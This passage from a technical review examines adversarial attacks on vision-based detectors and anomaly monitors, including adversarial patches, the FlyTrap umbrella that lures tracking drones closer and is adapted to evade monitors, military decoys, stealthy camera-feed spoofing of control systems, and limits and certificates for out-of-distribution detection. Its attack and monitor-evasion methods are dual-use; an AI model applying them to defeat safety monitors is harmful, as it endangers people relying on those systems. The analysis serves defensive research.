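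In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared digital and physical results for the same kinds of patch. They attacked a version of YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, that they had tuned to find cars in overhead images. Assuming full knowledge of the network, they optimised each pattern to lower the highest objectness score in the image, so that the detector would miss cars rather than mislabel them. The optimisation also favoured smooth patterns and printable colours.

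They first inserted the patches digitally and compared them with random patterns in the same places. Without any patch, the network's mAP was 56.2%.

| Position of patch | mAP, random pattern (%) | mAP, optimised pattern (%) | Fall in objectness, random (%) | Fall in objectness, optimised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 29.1 | 72.6 |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 85.5 |
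| Two strips beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 67.4 |

Woo and Lee attribute the loss of detection performance mainly to the optimised patterns. The objectness figures support this, but the mAP figures are less clear. On the roof, a random pattern lowered mAP by 36 points and the optimised one by 50, so more than two-thirds of the loss occurred without optimisation. This makes the effect of dazzle paint more plausible, since bold patterns may disrupt a network without being designed to exploit it. Two random strips beside the car had a much smaller effect.

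For the physical test, researchers filmed real cars from about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park. (The paper's table of physical results credits an earlier publication.) They divided the average objectness score with the printed patch by the average without it. On the side street, this ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for the roof patch but 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. The strips had reduced objectness most in the digital test, so the digital ranking did not predict which patch would work best outdoors. In the car park, the roof patch's ratio was 0.21 in one shaded trial and 0.75 in one sunlit trial.

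A patch can lower the objectness score without hiding the car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold κ is 0.5. A ratio of 0.25 reduces the score to about 0.23, and the box disappears. A ratio of 0.75 reduces it to about 0.68, so the box remains and an object-level OOD detector could examine the car and the colourful sheet on its roof. A partly effective patch may therefore trigger an alarm that a fully effective one would avoid. Averages over a whole video do not show how often each outcome would occur.

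Simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light lowered the network's mAP from 56.2% to 34.2% even on images without a patch. Woo and Lee conclude that including such weather in the optimisation did not improve the attack. Their objectness results support this in every comparison, but patches optimised with weather lowered mAP more than those optimised without it for every position, with or without weather in the test. Which patches make the stronger attack therefore depends on the measure that matters to the opponent.

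### RAND's test and the limits of distance

Zhang and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about patches. They drove a Jeep around a site with scrub, desert and buildings while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They placed printed patches on the Jeep or along its route and ran the footage through three object detectors. They had optimised the patches with complete knowledge of the detectors, and digital versions had reduced detection almost to zero.

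From around 100 feet (30 metres), the printed patches could make an object detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared.

Thirty metres is not a general limit, since Woo and Lee report substantial effects from 40 metres and some from 60. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it and the vehicle occupy. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 70-degree lens, a four-metre vehicle seen from 30 metres above is about 180 pixels long, and a one-metre patch is 46. From 120 metres, the vehicle is 46 pixels long and the patch 11. The patch fails if the object detector can still recognise a vehicle at that size but the pattern needs more detail to work.

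Zhang and colleagues suggest that an opponent might need patches the size of football fields against sensors hundreds of kilometres away. The estimate is most convincing if the object detector can find vehicles that occupy only a few pixels. A more powerful lens makes both the patch and the vehicle larger in the image, so distance alone does not protect a system that zooms in.

The viewing angle is another obstacle, because the opponent does not control the camera's position. A flat patch on a vehicle's roof appears half as long when the camera is 60 degrees from directly overhead, and it disappears when the camera is level with the roof. To hide the vehicle from every direction, the opponent also needs patterns that work on its sides.

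The study also argues that video would expose a moving vehicle even if the patch succeeded in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the object detector would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for a good tracking program to reconstruct its path. The average is right, but successive frames are not independent, so many of the detections might come together while the vehicle turns and the patch is at an angle where it works poorly, followed by a long gap. A burst of detections is easier to recognise as a real object than isolated ones, but a vehicle might cross the whole scene during a gap.

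The Jeep trial was small, two of its three object detectors had not been designed for desert conditions, and none had a class for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. A lack of inside knowledge might have been a smaller obstacle than the physical conditions. In a separate digital test on CIFAR-10, an opponent with full knowledge of a simple classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, while one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%.

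Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, partly because ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. This reduces the concern about specially optimised patterns, but concealment remains a problem because an object-level OOD detector has no box to score when a vehicle is hidden, whether by a sophisticated patch or a tarpaulin. Radar may still pick up a vehicle that the camera misses, but that benefit comes from the second sensor rather than from OOD detection.

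### An umbrella that draws drones closer

Another kind of attack keeps the box but changes its size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the NDSS 2026 security conference, describes such an attack on drones that follow a person. A tracking network draws a box around the person, and the control software moves the drone to keep the box the same size. A printed umbrella makes the box shrink onto a small part of its pattern. The software treats the smaller box as a sign that the person is moving away and flies the drone closer.

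Geometry predicts where the drone will stop. Let d₀ be its normal following distance, λ the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r the size of the false box relative to the umbrella. The drone settles at

d = λ r d₀

If the umbrella is 0.6 times the size of the person and the box covers half of it, a drone that normally follows at 12 metres moves in to 3.6 metres. The tracker's detection confidence stays high throughout. An object-level OOD detector can score the shrunken box, but it has nothing to score when a vehicle is hidden.

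Xie and colleagues first tested umbrellas against tracking networks that they knew fully. The most developed patterns were optimised for a series of decreasing distances. Against two networks, these patterns brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, an operator carried the drone in these trials instead of flying it, moving forward until the tracker's box returned to its original size.

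They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres. It came within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, on six flights and within 6 metres on three, but it never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed on six flights and the X1 on eight. Ten flights per drone give only rough estimates. If the flights were independent, the Mini 4 Pro's ten without a crash would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of up to 26%.

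Only one of the umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones. It came from the simpler version of the attack, which did not optimise for decreasing distances. Its pattern resembled a standing person, so in that respect it was closer to a decoy than to an abstract adversarial pattern. In digital tests with a known person and place, an ordinary printed photograph of the target did about as well as this simpler version, with average success rates of 36.0% and 33.9% respectively. With a new person in a new place, the rate for photographs fell to 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for patterns from the full method.

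The study also tested monitors, but no OOD detectors. PercepGuard checks whether a box changes shape and position over time as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of another object detector and checks whether the person's posture changes plausibly. The table shows how often each raised an alarm on test videos, averaged over four tracking networks.

| Situation | PercepGuard alarms (%) | VOGUES alarms (%) |
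|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracking | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3 |
| Attack that ignored the monitor | 60.7 | 88.8 |
| Attack adapted to the monitor | 2.8 | 52.4 |

Adapting the attack to evade PercepGuard almost eliminated PercepGuard's alarms. VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of the cases adapted to it, but an ordinary umbrella triggered it even more often. Relaxing VOGUES enough to tolerate umbrellas would probably let more attacks through, while leaving it unchanged would let anyone with an umbrella trigger the fallback. The adapted attacks were only a little less successful. Against one tracker, the average success rate fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when the attack was adapted to PercepGuard and to 69.4% when it was adapted to VOGUES.

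These monitor tests used digital versions of the umbrella in recorded videos, whereas the pattern that worked on the commercial drones had not been adapted to any monitor. Xie and colleagues therefore showed that a printed pattern could misdirect a commercial drone and that an adapted digital pattern could evade a monitor, but not that one printed pattern could do both. It is also largely unclear from these results how a novelty detector would have responded. It might have flagged the umbrella as an unusual object, or accepted the part inside the box because it looked like a person.

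### Decoys

A decoy can work by imitating a real weapon, without hiding anything or disrupting the network. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, describes two unarmed drones that Russia has sent alongside armed ones since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens the radar echo so that it resembles that of an armed Shahed attack drone. Citing media reports, Maurin says half of the drones in these swarms are decoys.

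The clearest benefit of a decoy is economic, because it costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, including a drone that costs about $2,500, and has built its own long-range decoy.

Firing at a decoy does not prove that the defenders' sensors or classifiers accepted it as real. Suppose defenders suspect that half of the approaching drones are unarmed but can't tell which. Considering cost alone, firing a $500,000 missile makes sense if an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage. With a $2,500 interceptor, the threshold is $5,000. Defenders may therefore shoot at many drones they think are probably decoys. The number of interceptors used shows that decoys impose a cost, but it does not give any detector's miss rate.

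Maurin discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He argues that deception should now target automated sensing and classification as well as human commanders, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers his own proposal, not something he observed. He suggests that an imitation may work best on first exposure, because a system can learn from confirmed examples to recognise it. He also hypothesises that even a rejected decoy might use up analysts' time or computing capacity.

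Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on their bases to lure missiles towards empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. A decoy only has to match what the sensor records from its actual position. A single camera far above a painted aircraft may not capture its lack of height, although a person standing beside it would notice, just as a person holding a Gerbera would see that it is made of foam.

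An OOD detector may be able to spot a crude decoy by its missing shadows, wrong proportions or unusual texture. It can use these clues only if the sensor captures them and they affect the features used to compute its score. As decoys become more realistic, their scores move closer to those of real objects. If a decoy produced exactly the same sensor data as the real object, any score computed from those data alone would be the same for both.

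## What can no input-novelty detector do, however well it is built?

Each attack described so far exploited a weakness of one particular detector, and a better detector might have resisted it. Other failures do not depend on the detector's design. If the opponent's inputs are similar enough to familiar ones, the data contain too little information to tell them apart, whatever score the detector uses.

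### A limit on every detector

Whatever its design, a detector divides all possible inputs into a set A that it flags and a remainder that it accepts. Its false alarm rate α is P(A), the probability that a familiar input falls into A. Its detection rate β is Q(A), where Q is now the distribution of the opponent's inputs. Total variation, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set of inputs. Since A is one such set,

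β − α = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q), and therefore β ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

This argument holds no matter how the detector chooses A, so it applies to networks of any size, to detectors not yet invented, and even to a detector whose designer knows Q exactly.

For example, suppose every image is clear, hazy or dark. These make up 70%, 20% and 10% of familiar inputs, but 50%, 20% and 30% of the opponent's, so the total variation is 0.2. A detector that flags every dark image has α = 10% and β = 30%, which is exactly the limit. If α may be only 1%, the detector can flag just one dark image in ten, and β falls to 3%. The limit would allow 21%, so even the best detector may not reach it.

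Averaging the same limit over all false alarm rates gives AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so a total variation (TV) of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most 59.5%.

The total variation between P and Q also depends on what the detector receives. Processing an image cannot increase it, so a detector that uses only a network's features faces a limit at least as strict as one that uses all the pixels. The feature-matching attack on CLIP exploits this by making two images' features nearly the same while their pixels still differ.

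### The perfect decoy

Suppose that real tanks make up 20% of familiar inputs and that a detector's false alarm rate is 1%. The opponent deploys decoys that look exactly like real tanks, so Q is simply the distribution of tank images. Even if every false alarm happened to involve a tank, the detector would flag only 1 percentage point of the 20, or one tank in twenty. Since it cannot tell decoys from tanks, it flags at most 5% of the decoys:

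β = P(flagged, given a tank) ≤ α / P(tank) = 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05

The general limit is much weaker here. Tanks make up 100% of the opponent's inputs and 20% of the familiar ones, so the total variation is 0.8 and the limit allows a detection rate of up to 81%. A detector that flagged every tank, real or not, would reach the general limit, but its α would be 20%.

If tanks made up only 1% of familiar inputs, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% could flag every decoy. It would also flag every real tank, and the low overall rate would hide this. Engineers can avoid the problem by measuring the false alarm rate on real tanks separately, because a perfect decoy triggers alarms at that rate. For an imperfect decoy, the detection rate is at most the false alarm rate on real tanks plus the total variation distance between images of real tanks and images of decoys. With a false alarm rate of 5%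 and a distance of 0.1, the detector catches at most 15% of decoys.

"Exactly like" has to include the surroundings. If real tanks usually appear on roads and the decoys stand in fields, an image-level detector can use that difference even when the decoys themselves are flawless.

### When watching longer helps

One frame may contain too little information, but a detector can combine many. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is useful for calculating the effect. It is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the opponent's inputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For independent frames the divergences add up, so n frames have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the total variation over the whole sequence:

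TV over n frames ≤ √(n × KL(Q‖P) / 2)

If the divergence is 0.0002 nats per frame, β can exceed α by at most 0.1 over 100 frames and by at most 0.5 over 2,500 frames. Both rates now apply to a single verdict on the whole sequence.

The best possible detector may do considerably worse than these ceilings. Suppose each frame yields one number with a bell-shaped distribution, and the opponent's inputs shift its average by 0.02 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.0002 nats. The best detector adds up the numbers and raises an alarm if the total is too high. The table gives its detection rate at ten frames a second when α is 5%.

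| Frames | Time | Ceiling on β − α | Best possible β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 2,500 | about 4 minutes | 0.50 | 26 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.00 | 64 |
| 27,000 | 45 minutes | no limit | 95 |

Watching longer works in this example because every frame adds independent evidence of the same small difference. Video frames overlap too much to be independent. If only every eighth frame counted as new evidence, roughly as in Cai and Koutsoukos's driving simulation, 2,500 frames would provide as much evidence as about 310 independent ones, and the ceiling would be about 0.18 instead of 0.5.

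Extra frames of the same view don't help detect a perfect decoy, because no frame contains any evidence that distinguishes the decoy from the real object. Even when extra frames would help, the vehicle may have to act before it has collected enough of them. For example, a car that must brake within two seconds gets only 20 frames at 10 frames per second.

### Attacks that stay hidden however long the detector watches

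An opponent who controls the sensor data can keep the evidence from accumulating. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, studied when such an opponent can push a camera-controlled system out of its safe region without alerting any anomaly detector. They call an attack stealthy if no detector's β exceeds its α by more than a chosen margin η at any time after the attack begins. They prove that an attack is stealthy if the divergence over the entire history stays below log(1/(1 − η²)). For η = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01 nats, so an attack that added 0.0002 nats per frame would reach it in 50 frames.

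To stay within it, the opponent shows the controller a false but physically consistent world. Take a system whose state x, such as a car's position and heading in its lane, follows

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where u is the controller's command, w is random disturbance, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. The opponent chooses a tiny false offset s and lets it grow as the uncontrolled system would, sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ. The opponent then replaces each camera image with the image the camera would have taken at e = x − s, and alters the other sensor readings to match. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

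eₜ₊₁ = A eₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The false state obeys the same equation as a real one. The controller works correctly and holds e near the centre of the lane, so the true position x follows s away from the centre. A plain recording of an ordinary road would not have this effect, because the recorded images would not respond to the steering.

A detector could notice only that the false state starts slightly off the path the car would otherwise have taken. A stable controller corrects this discrepancy as it would any small disturbance, so the discrepancy shrinks over time. The evidence at each step is proportional to the square of the discrepancy, and in the simplest case the total evidence stays finite however long the attack lasts.

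The attack depends on the physical system, the controller and the opponent's knowledge. The physical system must be unstable without control, meaning that small deviations grow on their own; otherwise the offset s would fade away. The controller must be stable, and one that corrects errors faster hides the attack better. Accurate perception helps the opponent in the same way. Khazraei and colleagues note that large perception errors would make a system harder to attack stealthily but would also make it drive worse.

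The opponent has to know the physics and be able to replace images inside the system, for instance through altered camera firmware, but does not need to know the perception network. If the physics is linear, as in the equation above, knowing A is enough to calculate the offset in advance. If it is nonlinear, an opponent who can also estimate the true state accurately can cause large deviations and stay hidden. Without an accurate estimate, the opponent has to trade damage against stealth.

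In one simulation, a car with a camera and a heading sensor travelled at 25 metres per second. Two standard anomaly detectors, both with α set to 5%, checked for inconsistencies. Under attack, the car drifted out of its lane to the left or right, depending on the sign of the offset. Over 1,000 runs, both detectors raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it.

The mathematical guarantee for this attack is much weaker than the simulation suggests. With the paper's noise levels and starting offset, the guarantee's formula cannot rule out a detector whose β exceeds its α by 0.84, even on the most favourable reading of the other constants. A starting offset ten times smaller would lower that margin to about 0.11 at best, but it would also slow the attack. In the linear model, the original offset grows by 2.5 centimetres a second and takes 40 seconds to reach a metre, while the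 smaller one would take almost seven minutes.

The simulated detectors also used the perception network's position estimate, not the image. The theory assumes that an image depends only on the car's state, whereas a real image also contains traffic, shadows and scenery. Khazraei and colleagues produced the false images by shifting real ones sideways by some pixels, and suggested selecting from earlier recordings as an alternative. Either method might leave traces that an OOD detector for images could find. Their theory establishes that suitable images would defeat every detector, but not how to make them.

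The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails to meet them may still be open to some other hidden attack. Khazraei and colleagues say one can prove that systems that are stable without control are more secure, but they leave the formal analysis to future work.

### Detecting a perturbation is nearly as hard as withstanding it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that, if computing time does not matter, a detector that only has to notice an attack can handle perturbations at most twice as large as those a classifier can handle while still giving the right answer.

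The theorem concerns a classifier that may also reject an input. Call it robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x itself correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the received image z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

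The new classifier gives the correct label whenever the opponent has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. Within ε of x, the detector gives the correct label to everything it accepts, so if it accepts z in step 1, the label is correct. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and therefore at most ε from x, so its label is also correct.

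Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver corrects the error by picking whichever of the two is nearer, which recovers the original only if noise flipped just one bit.

The search in step 2 is far too slow on a real network for the construction to be used in a product. Tramèr proposes it as a check on published claims. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε amounts to a claim to classify correctly under attacks at distance ε/2, and researchers have much more experience judging whether a classification claim is plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any known at the time.

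For one of the 12, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. The results for another, Lee and colleagues' framework for detecting both OOD inputs and attacks, implied 81% accuracy at 10/255, compared with a record of 59%.

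Tramèr's method probably understates these claims. For detectors that reported only error rates, he subtracted the missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary classification errors from 100%, so some inputs may have been subtracted more than once. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues reported rates of 19%, 20% and 5%, respectively, for an attack distance of 4.0. This leaves 56%, while the record at half that distance is 10%.

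The same researchers also reported good results on handwritten digits for changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An opponent allowed changes this large can often turn one genuine digit into another, so the reported attack cannot have been close to the worst case.

The 12 results could be correct, which would mean that their developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr considers this unlikely because the implied classifiers need extra computing time but no extra data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. For example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does far worse on new ones. Most of the 12 detectors had not been tested against an adaptive attack, and researchers later broke several. The record-holding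 classifiers in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021, so checking a new detector would require more recent ones.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust. Certified results, which come with a mathematical proof, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

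The theorem does not cover several kinds of attack. It concerns whether a system assigns a wrong known class to familiar images that an opponent has perturbed. A mailbox disguised as a stop sign falls outside it because a mailbox has no correct known class. The definition also counts every rejection of a perturbed image as a success, but in a runtime assurance system, rejecting a slightly altered stop sign would be an induced alarm.

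The proof does not cover patches. It adds two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε, but researchers usually measure a patch by the size of the connected area it covers, and these sizes do not add up as distances do. For example, if one small patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right, no small connected patch covers the difference between the original image and the final one. This makes patches harder to analyse in this way, but it does not make them easier to detect.

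### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs alone

OOD detectors mostly learn from familiar data but have to handle inputs unlike any they have seen. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in principle. They call OOD detection learnable if some training algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes as close as desired to the best detector of a given type. The same algorithm has to succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar input distributions in a stated collection, and for every proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

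If the collection contains all combinations, no algorithm succeeds, except in trivial cases. The obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs can come from either source. A convincing decoy creates this overlap. Suppose that one type of image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting this type of image causes errors on 0.5% of all inputs, while rejecting it causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting it causes errors on 25%, while rejecting it causes errors on only 5%. The best rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the familiar training data contain no information about that.

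Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that a detector can learn to separate them. Fang and colleagues also considered collections in which the two never coincide but may be arbitrarily close. For detectors based on fully connected networks, learning is then possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is of little practical help. The number of possible CIFAR-10 images has about 7,400 digits, and with a single familiar class, the type of detector would also have to be flexible enough to represent almost every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar.

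With enough data, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds if a fixed gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs and a classifier can learn the familiar classes. Such a gap might exist between photographs of animals and close-ups of fabric, but an opponent will try to close it, for instance with better decoys. The definition also fixes Q before training begins, whereas an opponent can examine the finished detector and choose Q to exploit its mistakes.

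Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to common evaluation measures and again proved several impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data suffices for every case in the collection, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This helps a safety engineer less than it might seem, because a guarantee that holds after an unknown amount of data does not show whether the data already collected are enough.

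### Detection, mitigation and computing power

The total variation limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. A real detector can fall far short of that limit. For example, a good encryption scheme produces messages that no practical computer can tell from random noise, although anyone with unlimited time could. An opponent may similarly be able to produce inputs that differ from familiar ones in ways no practical detector can recognise.

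*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses cryptographic methods to compare two defences against an opponent with limited resources: detection, which flags the opponent's inputs, and mitigation, which answers them correctly anyway. For classification, each defence is achievable whenever the other is. This agrees with Tramèr's conclusion, although the definitions differ.

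The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which each input has many acceptable answers. Under standard and some stronger cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where mitigation works but detection is provably impossible. They designed the task for the proof, and it does not resemble reading a camera image, but it shows that a defender may be able to withstand attacks they cannot detect.

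In a revised version of the paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask how much more computing power one side needs in order to win. They measure each side's resources by the size of the circuit it can run. For every classification task that a sufficiently small circuit can learn, they prove that at least one of these exists:

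- an attack of size about S that works against every defender much smaller than √S. The defender answers many of the opponent's inputs wrongly and flags them about as often as natural ones.
- a defence of size about S that works against every attacker much smaller than √S. It answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

Ignoring constant factors, a side with a budget of a trillion operations would win against opponents with far fewer than a million. The theorem does not determine which side that is, or which would win if their budgets were closer.

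A "noticeably different" flag rate can also be only slightly different. In one worked example, the defence guarantees only that either the opponent causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or the flag rate under attack differs from the natural rate by at least 0.001. If the natural rate is 5%, a defender would need roughly half a million independent inputs to detect a difference of 0.001 reliably. In the same example, there is an attack that causes errors on at least 21% of inputs and changes the flag rate by at most 0.02.

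Gluch and colleagues also give an explicit example of a classification task on which the attacker wins, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists. For some generative tasks, they prove that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where every fixed model of the permitted size fails. A perception network with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold is closer to the weaker defence, the fixed model, but no similar gap between the two defences is known for classification.

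### Whether the opponent can produce such inputs

The total variation limit matters only if the opponent can produce inputs with a distribution close to P. An opponent can usually choose among several distributions, depending on the available materials, access and time. The guaranteed detection rate is then at most α plus the smallest total variation distance between P and any of those distributions. That distance may be close to zero for an opponent who can rewrite the camera feed, but close to one for an opponent who can only paint a lorry in two colours. In the second case, a detector that catches nearly every such lorry is mathematically possible.

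Testing can show that an opponent's current inputs are detectable, but not that they are undetectable. For example, if a detector flags 60% of a set of decoys and 5% of real vehicles, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 0.55, so those decoys are imperfect. If the detector flags both equally often, a better detector might still separate them. The opponent can also replace any decoys that are detected.

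The defender can also change the limit by changing what the detector receives. A sharper lens or an additional sensor can increase the total variation and never reduces it, though the opponent may learn to imitate the new signal too. Each additional property that a decoy has to match, such as a radar echo, makes it more expensive, and a decoy that costs as much as the real weapon is of little use. None of the theorems accounts for this cost.

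## Which guarantees exist, and what does each assume about the opponent?

No detector can catch an opponent whose inputs are indistinguishable from familiar ones, so every guarantee must rule out some opponents. Certificates for small perturbations assume that the opponent's changes stay within a fixed size. Methods that can abstain allow almost any input, but they require each image to have a single correct label, and most need a large batch of inputs to reach a decision. Conformal methods, which bound the false alarm rate, assume that nobody is interfering.

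### Certified low confidence near an unfamiliar image

A certificate has to rule out every damaging change an attack could make. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by calculating a range for every value in the network. It starts with the range allowed for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, then works forward layer by layer, finding the lowest and highest output that each neuron could produce from the ranges before it. No permitted change can push the score above the top of the final range.

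Consider a detector with two pixel values and two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

S(x) = a − b

For an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, a is 0.7, b is 0.8 and the score is −0.1. If ε is 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. Neuron a is largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, so it ranges from 0.4 to 1.0, while b ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. The score is therefore at most 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the threshold τ is 0.5, the detector flags this image whatever the opponent does within the budget.

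The bound is safe but loose. Neuron a reaches 1.0 only when x₁ is 0.6, and b falls to 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.4, so no single image does both. The highest score the opponent can reach is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would still be robust on this image, but IBP could not prove it. The gap between the bound and the true maximum tends to widen with every layer, so developers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

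*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, a method for guaranteeing that a classifier's confidence stays low around an out-of-distribution input. The familiarity score is this confidence, the classifier's highest softmax probability. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper limit on the difference between any two logits, and therefore on the confidence. The network is trained to classify familiar images correctly and to keep the confidence limit low around a large collection of outliers. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, and a network trained on them provably stays below 22.7% for one photograph of a chimpanzee under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

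Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, divided the work between two networks. Their detector, ProoD, has a small network that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar, and only this network needs IBP. A separate classifier, which can have any design, gives each class y a probability p(y | x). ProoD combines them as

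confidence in y = q(x) × p(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where K is the number of classes. Because p(y | x) is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q(x). With ten classes, a proof that q stays below 0.2 near some image limits the confidence to 28%, even if the opponent has complete control over the classifier.

The table gives results for both methods. Certified AUROC is the probability that an unaltered familiar image scores above the proven upper limit on the score of a randomly chosen unfamiliar image. "GOOD, 80%" applies the confidence limit to only the easiest 80% of the outliers, because the outlier collection for CIFAR-10 included some images of familiar classes. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of nine types of animal.

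| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Radius ε | Accuracy (ordinary training), % | AUROC without attack, % | Certified AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers | Classrooms | 0.03 | 96.3 (95.5) | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| GOOD | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7 (99.4) | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| GOOD, 80% | CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.01 | 90.1 (90.1) | 93.3 | 55.2 |
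| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.01 | 95.0 (95.0) | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.01 | 77.2 (77.4) | 100.0 | 22.5 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3 (96.3) | 96.9 | 57.5 |

The guarantee is excellent when house numbers are the in-distribution images, but it is close to chance or worse on harder tasks. For handwritten letters, the strongest attack lowered GOOD's AUROC to 53.8%, while the proof guarantees only 3.3%, so the true worst case lies between the two. ProoD's worst case is known much more precisely, because attacks in its main comparison came within 1.4 percentage points of the certified figures. A tighter proof would therefore hardly improve those figures.

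On CIFAR-10, GOOD is as accurate as the same network with ordinary training, but the network has to be fairly shallow to keep the bounds tight, which limits its accuracy. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. ProoD avoids nearly all of this loss of accuracy, and its classifier, a ResNet-18, reaches 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

For a runtime assurance system, the certified miss rate matters more than the certified AUROC, and it is much worse. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD's guaranteed miss rate was 99.9% or 100% in every comparison, so almost no detection was guaranteed. Attacks achieved miss rates of at least 98.7%. An upper limit on the confidence prevents a miss only if it lies below τ, and ProoD's limits were usually above it. ProoD's small network did better on its own. With Restricted ImageNet as the familiar set,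 it provably detected at least 36% of car photographs under attack, compared with 48% without an attack.

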